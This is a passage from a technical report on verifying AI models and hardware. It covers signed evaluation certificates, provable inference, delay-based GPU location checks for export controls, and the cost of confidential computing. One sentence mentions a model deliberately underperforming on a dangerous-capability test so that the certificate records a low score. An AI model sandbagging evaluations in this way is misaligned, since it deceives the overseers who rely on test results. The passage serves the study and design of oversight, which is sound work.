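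A certificate can also include earlier certificates for its inputs, so a trained model's certificate could contain the one for its dataset. If a base model's developer had started such a chain, it could cover the base model's training data, which AICert did not.

Although the prototype uses an H100, Akkus and Rimac list no Nvidia report among the certificate's contents. The chain of signatures starts with Intel's attestation of the controller. They describe how the controller attests the virtual machine, but not how it checks the GPU. A reader therefore has Intel's signature on the controller, but has to trust the controller for everything else in the certificate.

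The ephemeral properties are also less reliable than the hashes. CACTEE estimates energy use from software tools and hardware specifications, because a cloud virtual machine may not have access to the power sensors. It estimates location partly from network delays and partly from what the cloud provider declares. The signature proves that CACTEE's software produced these figures, but not that they are correct. Akkus and Rimac present both methods as proofs of concept that others could replace.

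They tested the system on 12 public assets, including these five.

| Asset | What CACTEE computed | Time | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca, a text dataset | Number of distinct system prompts | 2 min 40 s | 2.6 Wh |
| ImageNet's validation images | Image metadata | 8 min 30 s | 9.5 Wh |
| A Linux kernel for the Raspberry Pi | Installable packages, built from source | 59 min 1 s | 67.6 Wh |
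| SmolLM-135M, a language model | Performance on GPQA, a science benchmark | 1 h 5 min 19 s | 119.0 Wh |
| The Stack, a dataset of source code | Licenses and comment languages in two programming languages | 2 h 58 min 38 s | 197.8 Wh |

Most certificates were between 14 and 25 kilobytes, small enough to publish easily. Akkus and Rimac did not repeat the jobs outside an enclave, so the table doesn't show how much time or energy certification added. CACTEE demonstrates a wide range of certificates, but none for large models. SmolLM-135M has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the Llama model in Attestable Audits.

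EQTY Lab's commercial product Verifiable Compute, launched with Intel and Nvidia in December 2024, has a similar aim and uses a public ledger, according to Hedera's *New Verifiable Compute Solution from EQTY Lab, Intel, and NVIDIA Anchors Trust* (2024). In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk on behalf of EQTY Lab, Morrison (2025) puts the product's computing overhead at 10% but doesn't explain how the company measured it.

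### A worked certificate: "model M scored S on test T"

The MMLU result from Attestable Audits makes a convenient example. Suppose a company wants to publish a certificate that reads "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 51.4% on MMLU". The enclave would have to sign a digest along these lines:

$$d = H\big(h_{\text{weights}} \,\|\, h_{\text{settings}} \,\|\, h_{\text{questions}} \,\|\, h_{\text{scoring}} \,\|\, S\big)$$

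Each *h* is a hash and *S* is the score. The full certificate needs a few more parts to show what kind of machine signed *d* and when.

| Part of the certificate | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Testing one model and naming another |
| Hash of the inference code and settings, including any hidden instructions | Changing the model's behavior without changing its weights |
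| Hash of the 500 questions | Leaving out the hard ones |
| Hash of the scoring code | Choosing a more generous rule afterward |
| The score, under the same signature | Attaching a different score |
| Measurement of the enclave's software, with public source code | A program that signs made-up results |
| CPU maker's signature and certificate chain | A forgery made outside an enclave |
| GPU report, if a GPU did the work | Modified firmware, or a GPU with its protections off |
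| Entry in a public registry | Backdating |

The scoring code can change the result considerably. The Llama model sometimes gave an answer that the software couldn't read as A, B, C or D. Counting those answers as wrong gives a score of 51.4%, while leaving them out gives 57.4%. Schnabl and colleagues also cite a Llama score of 66.7% from prompts that included five worked examples. A certificate that named only the benchmark could be consistent with any of these scores.

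In this example, anyone can download the weights and the questions and compare the hashes. With a closed model and a secret test, the public would see only hashes and a score, and would have to rely on someone who had seen the originals, such as the regulator in Attestable Audits. The auditor could later publish the questions, once the test is retired, so that anyone could check them against the original hash.

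CACTEE requires the test code to be public, although the questions can be a confidential input. In Attestable Audits, the auditor can keep both the code and the questions secret. Public code lets every reader check the scoring rule, but it also shows the developer how the test works.

Even a complete certificate would not show that *T* is a good test. MMLU has been public for years, and the model may have trained on it. Trask and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schaeffer and others, who found that such contamination inflates scores, and more so in larger models. The hash of the questions proves which questions the enclave used, but not whether the model had seen them before. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, and the certificate would accurately record the low score.

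The certificate covers only one run, too. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.514 \times 0.486}{500}} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. The three CPU runs in the cost comparison used the same quantized model and scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6%. A company that needed 52% could simply run the test again. This would be easy with CACTEE, which gives each certificate to the owner of the asset, who can then show only the best one. Attestable Audits makes it harder, because the auditor takes part in every run.

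### Is M the model that users get?

The certificate also doesn't show whether the company serves *M* to its users. The third step of Attestable Audits addresses this, but only for users whose prompts go to an attested enclave and whose software checks the signatures. The company could serve the audited model to those users and a cheaper one to everyone else.

Offering the attested service to many users would also take more engineering. The design starts a fresh enclave for each user session, so that nothing from one conversation can reach the next. Copying the model into the prototype's enclave took up to two minutes, which would be a long wait for a first answer.

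Even if the weights match, the audit and the public service may use different system prompts, the hidden instructions given to a model before each conversation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a prototype on an H100 that signs the system prompt together with the model's hash, the inputs and the output. If the audit and the public service both did this, a user could compare hashes to check whether the two system prompts match, without seeing either prompt.

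A cryptographic proof could provide the same link without an enclave or a chip maker's signature. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proved test scores this way in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, and proposed challenges to check that a model in use has the tested weights. The proofs take a lot of computation, and their largest examples were small transformers, the type of network behind language models.

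Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much larger system, FlashProve, in November. The provider first publishes a commitment to a model's weights, which serves the same purpose as a hash, and can then prove that this model produced a particular answer. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. Making the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and 94 times under the heaviest load.

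Proving every answer would be far too expensive, but spot checks might be affordable. At 72 times the usual cost per answer, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to the provider's GPU bill. The provider would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones it had to prove. Otherwise, it could use the audited model only for those.

A secret test would still need an enclave even with FlashProve, because whoever makes the proof has to know the prompt. An auditor could run the test in an enclave that also computes FlashProve's commitment to the weights. Users could then check the public service against the same commitment, and the provider could serve them from ordinary GPUs.

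## Verifying where a GPU is, 2024–2026

CACTEE's location estimates depend partly on the cloud provider's claims. An export-control authority needs stronger evidence, because the chip's owner may be lying about where it is. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers buy them through shell companies in other countries and ship them to China. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites an estimate that about 100,000 restricted GPUs reached China in 2024, with a plausible range of tens of thousands to one million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, has no reliable way to track a chip after export.

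A GPU's attestation report proves which chip signed it but does not contain the chip's location. Delay-based location verification combines this proof with the time the signed reply takes to arrive, which limits how far away the chip can be.

### How a delay limits a distance

In its simplest form, the check has three steps.

1. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the GPU a random challenge and starts a clock.
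2. The GPU signs the challenge with its attestation key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature.

The random challenge serves as the nonce. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 kilometers per second. The signal has to go out and back within the round-trip time *t*, so the distance *d* to the chip can be at most

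$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}, \qquad \text{for example} \qquad \frac{200{,}000 \times 0.010}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ km}$$

for a round trip of 10 milliseconds (ms). Each millisecond therefore allows another 100 km.

| Round-trip time | Greatest possible distance in fiber |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km |
| 200 ms | 20,000 km, which is anywhere on Earth |

Most chips are much closer than the limit, because cables don't run in straight lines and routers add delay. A long delay therefore proves very little. The owner can add delay, but can't make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. Mulligan notes that added delay would make the range of possible locations suspiciously wide, perhaps the whole globe, and that this could alert a regulator.

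If a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, a reply to a landmark in the city within 18 ms rules out China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is more than 1,800 km away. Ruling out mainland China is harder for a chip in Taiwan. The strait between them is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on Taiwan's coast there would need a reply within about 1.3 ms.

Using several landmarks can narrow the location further, because the chip must be where the circles around them overlap. The two-thirds figure applies only to fiber. Radio and satellite links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so a limit that holds for any link has to allow 1,500 km for a 10 ms round trip.

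### Signing takes time too

The clock also runs while the GPU signs the challenge. If signing takes time *s*, the landmark measures

$$t = \frac{2d}{v} + s.$$

A fixed signing time would do no harm, since the landmark could subtract it. The trouble comes from variation. Suppose signing takes anywhere from 100 to 150 ms. If the landmark subtracts 100 ms, an honest chip next door that happened to take 150 ms appears to be as much as

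$$\frac{200{,}000 \times 0.050}{2} = 5{,}000 \text{ km}$$

away. If the landmark subtracts 150 ms instead, a chip that signs in 100 ms can be 5,000 km farther away than it appears. Either way, 50 ms of unexplained variation would spoil even the easy case in Kuala Lumpur.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated design document with no named author, proposes that each landmark send about 20 pings (short messages that request an immediate reply) and keep the lowest time. This removes occasional delays but not the minimum time that signing takes, and it doesn't show whether an owner has found a way to sign faster.

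The landmark could also check the chip's identity first and then time a simpler exchange that needs no signature. But a GPU usually can't run such an exchange without the server's CPU handling the network connection. If the CPU answers the pings alone, the delay shows where the CPU is, and the GPU might be somewhere else. The design document therefore calls for the CPU only to relay messages that the GPU has signed, which puts the signing time back into the measurement. According to the document, newer products that place the CPU and GPU side by side limit how far apart the two can be.

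### Brass and Aarne's proposal

The delay-based method is much older than AI export controls, but Brass and Aarne (2024) applied it to those controls in detail. Their paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, was published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They first considered GPS, which is accurate to between 3 and 100 meters but often can't be received inside a data center and can be faked with about $200 of equipment. Locating a chip from nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi would probably require an antenna on the chip. Delays give a much rougher position, with an error of between 10 and 1,000 km, but they are harder to fake and probably need no new hardware.

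Brass and Aarne consider it much easier to confirm that a chip is outside a restricted country than to find an unknown chip anywhere in the world, a task for which they list several unsolved problems. They think the easier check is worth adding to chips as soon as possible. The owner has to cooperate in both cases. According to Brass and Aarne, the method lets owners make verifiable claims about a chip's location and doesn't allow anyone to track the chip against the owner's will.

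They estimate that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Later estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the same annual range but applies the $1 million figure to firmware alone. At $25,000 a year each, $1 million would keep 13 landmarks running for three years, with nothing left for firmware. That might be enough to cover a few countries where smuggling is common, but not the whole world. Even $12.5 million a year is a small expense for a company that sells hundreds of thousands of chips.

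The published evidence on accuracy comes mostly from ordinary computers. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which describes a location service built to tolerate some dishonest landmarks, reports locating machines to within 100 km across much of the area it tested. The design document says this took 450 landmarks in the United States and cites another study that reached similar precision in Europe with 80. *GeoFINDR* (2025) uses network delays to locate virtual machines rented from cloud companies. It does not try to locate customers' data, since clouds copy data between sites. Locating a chip leaves a similar gap, because someone in China can use a GPU in Malaysia over the internet.

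These services get their precision by calibration. Landmarks ping one another, and the service plots delay against known distance and draws a curve with about 95% of the points below it. The curve gives a tighter limit than the speed of light does, but for roughly one pair in twenty the true distance is greater than the curve allows. The design document proposes flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days, which works for passing disturbances. However, a data center with an unusually direct connection would exceed the curve's limit on every reading, so an honest owner could come under suspicion.

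### The H100 prototype

Avellar and Grunewald write that a "rudimentary version" of delay-based verification has been "successfully prototyped" on Nvidia H100s. They don't say who built it, and the sources they cite in that passage are about later Nvidia software. Transformer also mentions a successful H100 demonstration without saying who carried it out. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports mandatory location checks, says on its campaign page *The Chip Security Act* that working H100 prototypes exist, but it gives no names either.

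Transformer adds that the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in a region they choose. This suggests that landmarks don't need specially built servers. It also means that the prototype relied on Google's claims about where the landmarks were. The design document recommends avoiding landmarks on a cloud company's private network, because such networks can add delay, so Google's may not be the best choice for precise measurements.

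None of these accounts gives the number of GPUs, their distance from the landmarks, the measured delays, the signing time or the error, or describes an attempt to fool the check. The Center for AI Safety claims that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), but does not tie that figure to a particular test. To guarantee 80 km from a single landmark, the round trip, minus a known signing time, would have to take less than 0.8 ms. An H100's signing time might be consistent enough for this, but establishing that would require published timings.

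Lucid Computing, which develops verification systems for AI hardware, could plausibly have built the earlier demonstration, but nothing published confirms it. In its post *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company lists location verification among the products it is developing, but doesn't claim to have built the demonstration or report any location results. The post describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight H100s each. One goal is to detect when someone moves a GPU without permission.

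In Lucid's new design, a separate board starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and establishes the server's identity. An auditor then checks the physical location against that identity, so the design doesn't seem to rely mainly on delays. The institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid beforehand, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed. If they keep to this, the project should produce much better evidence than the H100 demonstration has, though on only 16 GPUs.

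Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of delay-based verification as "High", the same rating they give site visits. The physics supports a high rating when the owner cooperates and a landmark is nearby, but published measurements of data-center GPUs signing challenges provide little support for it.

### Nvidia's opt-in software

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that could estimate a chip's location (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, carried by The Standard). Customers would install the software voluntarily, mainly to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. It would use the chips' confidential computing features and measure the delay in communicating with servers run by Nvidia. Blackwell chips would get it first because they have more security features for attestation,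 and Nvidia was looking at options for Hopper and the older Ampere generation.

An Nvidia official said the location estimate would be about as good as those of other internet services, but gave no figure in kilometers. Video sites use such estimates to check which country a viewer is in, and people routinely get around them. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*, the software also tracks power use, memory, errors and configuration, and can't switch a GPU off remotely. The lack of a remote off switch matters to Nvidia because China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned the company about possible backdoors in its chips.

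The software appears to be the product Nvidia now calls Fleet Intelligence. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays a report in MIT Technology Review, which asked Nvidia about Fleet Intelligence in October 2026. Avellar and Grunewald's September paper describes the location feature as under development and due to appear first on Blackwell. Neither account confirms that customers can use it yet.

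According to Reuters, the data go to the customer and to Nvidia. The software is a service for data-center operators, and Nvidia runs the servers that measure the delay. BIS would learn a chip's location only if the customer or Nvidia passed it on. The Center for AI Safety says this arrangement protects privacy, since companies would hold the data and notify the government only after finding credible evidence of diversion. On the same page, the Center argues that chip companies "profit from every chip sold, regardless of where it ends up". If that is right, a regulator has good reason to want the delay measured by servers that Nvidia doesn't run.

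Opt-in software is also unlikely to catch smugglers directly, because they won't install it. But it can help honest buyers show that their chips are where they should be, leaving fewer to investigate. To narrow the search this way, BIS would need a list of exported chips and their expected locations. Brass and Aarne recommend such a registry, and Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS could create one.

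Even compulsory software would not reveal a diversion while it was happening. A GPU can answer a challenge only when it has power and a network connection, so the method doesn't work while the chip is in a shipping container or a warehouse. Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. The first sign would be a chip that never responds after delivery, and a shell company could make excuses for weeks or disappear.

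### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, could require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on May 9, 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House version unanimously in March 2026.

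The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment, instead of the original 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions and points out that delay-based verification is one of about four options. Commerce could instead accept periodic inspections. Another option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), is a company's own attestation, in the ordinary sense of a formal statement. The Act could therefore take effect without any GPU signing a challenge. Having these alternatives helps data centers that keep their chips off the internet, where landmarks can't reach them.

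Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls inspections "periodic" and doesn't require surprise visits. An owner with advance notice could arrange what inspectors see. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. A simple attestation check, with no landmark or clock, would have exposed the replicas because a non-working server can't sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number and confirming the result by attestation of a powered-on chip.

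The chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House version, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

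Nvidia had already publicly acknowledged that it could develop a system to send "limited telemetry", including location, as quoted in Mulligan's May 2025 article. But a chip can report a location without proving it, so Nvidia's statement doesn't settle whether the method would withstand a determined smuggler. The method can fairly be called untested on the public evidence, but it is much harder to call it infeasible now that Nvidia has built its own delay-based software.

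Industry groups also worry about cost and losing customers. According to Transformer, some argue that foreign governments may distrust chips that report their location and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters reply that location checks could make it safe to sell more chips to countries where smuggling is a risk. Both effects are possible, but no demonstration so far shows how large either would be.

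The bill is not yet law. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), and Rehman expected the final text in December. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip measures for the package for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The notice doesn't list the measures, so it's unclear whether they include the Chip Security Act.

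### Recognizing a GPU by its physical traits

All the schemes above identify a GPU by its secret key. If an owner managed to extract the key, a computer in the permitted country could answer the landmarks while the GPU ran elsewhere. Two research prototypes from 2026 are designed to recognize the GPU itself by tiny manufacturing differences.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) use a program that makes a GPU's processing units repeatedly compete to read a shared counter and add one to it. An H200 has 132 of these units, called streaming multiprocessors. Each unit records the number it reads, which depends on when it reaches the counter. The order in which the units arrive differs between GPUs, even those of the same model, so the recorded numbers together form a fingerprint.

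A fixed fingerprint would be easy to record and replay, so the program takes a random number, called a seed, that determines which thread (a single stream of instructions) each unit enters in the race and how long it waits before starting. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A landmark would later send one of those seeds as a challenge and compare the reply with the record.

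Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s, running each one ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They put eight runs from each set of ten on record and used the other two as test replies. The software matched each test reply to the closest fingerprint on record. It identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%) and every time when it used the better match from a pair of runs (98.5% to 100%).

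These are good results for 24 chips of one model. But even a GPU that isn't on record has a closest match, so a real check would have to decide whether the match is close enough. The accuracy figures don't measure how often such a check would accept an unrecorded GPU. Tee and Happel also leave open whether fingerprints still match after transport, changes in temperature and years of use, and whether someone could predict a chip's reply without having the chip.

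The method would also need a large supply of seeds, because each one is safe to use only once. One check a day for five years would take about 1,826 seeds. At eight recorded runs per seed, as in the test, and 2.9 seconds per run, registration would occupy each GPU for

$$1{,}826 \times 8 \times 2.9 \approx 42{,}000 \text{ seconds,}$$

or nearly 12 hours before the sale.

The 2.9-second running time is a bigger problem for measuring distance. A variation of 1%, or 29 ms, would add 2,900 km to the chip's possible distance. An owner who made the program 7% faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, would gain about 200 ms, enough for the GPU to be anywhere on Earth. To keep the uncertainty below 100 km, the verifier would have to know the running time to within one part in 2,900. Tee and Happel recognize that the time has to be consistent and hard to shorten, but they don't report how much it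 varied. Their experiment tested only identification and did not use landmarks or measure distances.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured GPU locations. They wrote for customers renting GPUs who want to check that the provider has supplied the promised chip at the promised site, though they also discuss export controls. Their program measures how long each streaming multiprocessor takes to reach different regions of memory. The resulting map of delays serves as a fingerprint and reveals the type of chip. For example, the map of a B200, a Blackwell GPU built from two pieces of silicon, splits into two equal halves. The program then hashes a summary of the map together with network measurements into what they call a topology certificate, which needs no signature from Nvidia.

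For the network measurements, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small probes at known places around the world. A probe's round-trip time to the B200's server gives a circle by the formula above. The nearest probe measured 0.79 ms, so the server had to be within

$$\frac{200{,}000 \times 0.00079}{2} = 79 \text{ km}$$

of it. Of the 169 probes that got a reply, one gave a physically impossible time, probably because its owner had registered the wrong location. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of the claimed data center. All 11 decoy sites fell outside the permitted region. The 44 km is apparently the distance between the best estimate and the claimed site, so the 79-km circle is the safer figure to rely on.

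| Test | Tightest circle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B200, 168 probes | 79 km | 11 of 11 decoys rejected |
| V100, an older Nvidia GPU, 167 probes | 298 km | 11 of 11 decoys rejected |
| Earlier test at a site in Sofia, 30 vantage points | 3,168 km | 9 decoys rejected, 1 wrongly accepted |

The precision depends mainly on the distance to the nearest probe, which is why the V100 result is weaker. In the Sofia test, Reykjavik also passed as a possible location. Alpay and Alpay report 11 decoys in that test, but their results table lists only ten decoys and the claimed site.

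Rejecting distant decoys is a lenient test. The decoys in the Sofia test were spread around the world, and New York, the rejected decoy that came closest to passing, missed by 3,158 km. Alpay and Alpay don't list the decoys for the B200. A regulator would care more about whether the method can distinguish two sites on either side of a border. A 79-km circle might well be small enough for that, if landmarks were equally dense near the border.

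The fingerprint test was also easier than the results make it look. The classifier was right 100% of the time, but it was choosing between an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with different numbers of multiprocessors. Tee and Happel tried to separate two GPUs of the same model, but Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that they did not. This matters because a smuggler would naturally leave behind a GPU of the same model.

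They argue that the fingerprint prevents one machine from answering for another, because the reply is tied to the GPU's map of delays. In the B200 test, however, the probes timed replies from an open network port on the server, which do not involve the GPU. Hashing the map and the network times into one certificate shows that nobody has altered them since, but not that the GPU was in the server that answered. To prove that, the GPU would have to produce something only it can produce while the landmark is timing the reply. Scanning the whole chip took about 2.5 seconds, so this would have the same timing problem as Tee and Happel's method.

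## Speed and scale across the prototypes

Relying on attested hardware adds three kinds of overhead. The machine has to produce an attestation and a verifier has to check it, the workload runs more slowly in confidential mode, and people spend time agreeing on what may run.

Among the six cases, only OpenMined's pilot measured how long the human work took. Pour Demain measured the slowdown from confidential mode on GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues measured the slowdown from an enclave on a CPU. The most useful timings of attestation itself come from Secure Minions and EnclaveX, two systems outside the six cases. Most of the evidence on confidential mode comes from separate benchmarks.

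### Attestation takes seconds

Secure Minions, a research prototype that a Stanford University group released in 2025, lets someone chat with a language model on a rented H100 without revealing the conversation to the cloud company. According to *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, the user's computer agrees on a fresh encryption key with the enclave and asks for attestations from the CPU and the GPU. It sends a prompt only after comparing the virtual machine's measurement with a hash the researchers publish.

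The relying party was an ordinary user who wanted to protect their own messages, not an outside party who wanted to learn about the machine's owner, but an auditor's software would go through much the same steps. The user also had to trust Microsoft, because the demonstration ran on Azure with closed-source virtual machine software.

The checks took two to six seconds at the start of each chat, including the requests to Microsoft's and Nvidia's attestation services. Schambach and colleagues measured a shorter time for an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H200, averaging 1.16 seconds over 100 attestations with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. Their own system, EnclaveX, also attests the application, which added about 0.015 seconds.

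However, Schambach and colleagues ran the verifier on the same host as the virtual machine and stored Intel's certificates there in advance. They skipped the explicit check of the CPU's quote because Intel's verification software didn't recognize their pre-production system. They also skipped any GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognize. Two to six seconds is probably a better estimate for a remote auditor.

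Either figure is negligible for an evaluation, because the machine typically attests once, at startup, and six seconds is less than 0.2% of a one-hour test. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) points out that attesting at startup adds no delay to individual answers.

Location checks are the exception, since a variation of 0.03 seconds in signing time would correspond to about 3,000 km. However, Schambach and colleagues timed the whole exchange, and the GPU's signing time alone may vary much less.

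### Why the link to the CPU is slow

Confidential mode barely slows computation on a Hopper GPU itself, because the GPU's memory sits in the same package as its processor, behind hardware firewalls, and so needs no encryption. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with external memory chips, encrypts traffic between its processor and memory, according to Nvidia's release notes (2025).

The main slowdown occurs when data leave the package. The GPU can't read the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The driver encrypts the data and puts them in the buffer, and the GPU copies them out and decrypts them. Results return the same way. The driver also encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU.

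Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured transfer speeds on B200 GPUs. With confidential mode on, large transfers reached about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and only 3.5 in another, where they reached 51.6 with the mode off. At those speeds, loading a 70-gigabyte model onto one GPU would take between 7 and 20 seconds instead of 1.4. Adding CPU threads didn't help, because the current software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single core.

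Commands are tiny, but there are many of them. Sending one took 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of about 12. A language model produces text in steps, and each step adds one token to every answer in progress. Asad and Grunseid therefore estimate the extra time per step as

$$\text{commands per step} \times 12\ \mu\text{s}, \qquad \text{for example} \qquad 185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2 \text{ ms.}$$

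In the example, a 9-billion-parameter model answered eight requests at once. Each step took 4.51 milliseconds with confidential mode off and 6.79 milliseconds with it on. The difference of 2.28 milliseconds was close to the estimate. Confidential mode made each step 50% longer and cut throughput, measured in tokens per second, by a third. "Overhead" can mean either percentage in benchmarks, so their results are hard to compare when the slowdown is large.

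If the same model took 100 milliseconds per step, the extra 2.2 milliseconds would add only 2.2%. The percentage overhead therefore usually shrinks as models and prompts get larger. Pour Demain's inspection tool increased the overhead of confidential mode because it turned off CUDA Graphs, which multiplied the number of commands.

### One GPU and very different results

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) added an H200 to the H100 study that OpenMined had cited. They used vLLM to run models of 8, 14 and 70 billion parameters on one GPU at a time. Throughput fell by less than 9% in every case, and the largest model showed no measurable loss on the H100.

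The percentage overhead in that last result could be larger on a faster set-up for the same model. To fit the 70-billion-parameter model on one GPU, Zhu and colleagues compressed it to four bits per weight, and it then produced only about 2.5 tokens per second. Each token took around 400 milliseconds, so even a delay of several milliseconds would be a small percentage of the total.

In the Secure Minions tests, confidential mode reduced queries per second by 22% for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one, averaged over several batch sizes (the number of requests the GPU handles together). Biderman and colleagues conclude that the slowdown is negligible from 10 billion parameters up, although they tested no models between 8 and 32 billion.

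EnclaveX did much worse. Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights on TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's optimized software. The other two groups also tested a model of that size, so the results can be compared.

| Study | GPU | Requests at once | Reported overhead, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | 1 | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200 | 1 | 8.8% |
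| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 4 to 16 | 4.6% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | 1 to 64 | 62.8% falling to 35.0% |

Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Schambach and colleagues appear to present 35.0% as a loss of throughput, which would mean that each token took about 54% longer. But they also report that the time between tokens rose by only 35.2%. If 35% is the extra time per token, throughput fell by about 26%.

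The rest of the gap probably comes from the software. Optimized software with compressed weights shortens each step, so a fixed delay per step takes up a larger share of it. The processors and drivers also differed, and no one has rerun these tests on a single machine to separate the causes. The effect of batch size is unsettled too. Overhead fell as batches grew in the EnclaveX tests, but Biderman and colleagues saw it rise significantly at 32 requests or more and did not explain why.

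All these tests kept the model in GPU memory, but *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine that has to keep changing models. One H100 served three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with room for only one at a time, and received requests for 20 minutes under various traffic patterns. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher with confidential mode off. About 70% of requests finished within 40 seconds with the mode off, compared with 50% with it on. When the limit was 80 seconds, more than 90% finished in both modes.

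They attribute most of the difference to encrypting and decrypting each model as it loads. An evaluator who puts thousands of questions to one model loads it only once. Loading would matter more if a service like the one in Attestable Audits, which starts a fresh enclave for each user, moved to GPUs.

### Stock and patched software on Blackwell

On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid found losses of 34% to 39% for an 8-billion-parameter model running on SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. A small copy at the end of each step caused the losses. Ordinarily, the GPU starts on the next token while the CPU is still reading the last one. In confidential mode, the software had to wait for the copy to finish, which left the GPU idle. With 64 requests at once, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.

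Moving the copy to a separate thread removes most of the wait. After this and other patches, the loss was at most 0.6% in tests with up to 32 simultaneous requests. In separate tests with different prompt and answer lengths, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. These patched results come from a 72-billion-parameter model, so they can't be compared directly with the losses for the 8-billion one. But Asad and Grunseid report that patching cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds in one single-GPU test, matching the speed without confidential mode, though they don't name the model.

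An outside party can't assume the patched figure applies, because the main serving programs did not include the patch by default when Asad and Grunseid wrote. A developer who adds the patch also changes the software in the virtual machine, so an auditor who checks that software by its hash would need new reference values and a chance to review the changes.

Nvidia published its own results for a 397-billion-parameter model on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, again with patched software. The headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations of prompt length and load in the table reached that. Losses ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%, which are still small and fit the range that Asad and Grunseid found.

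### From one GPU to eight

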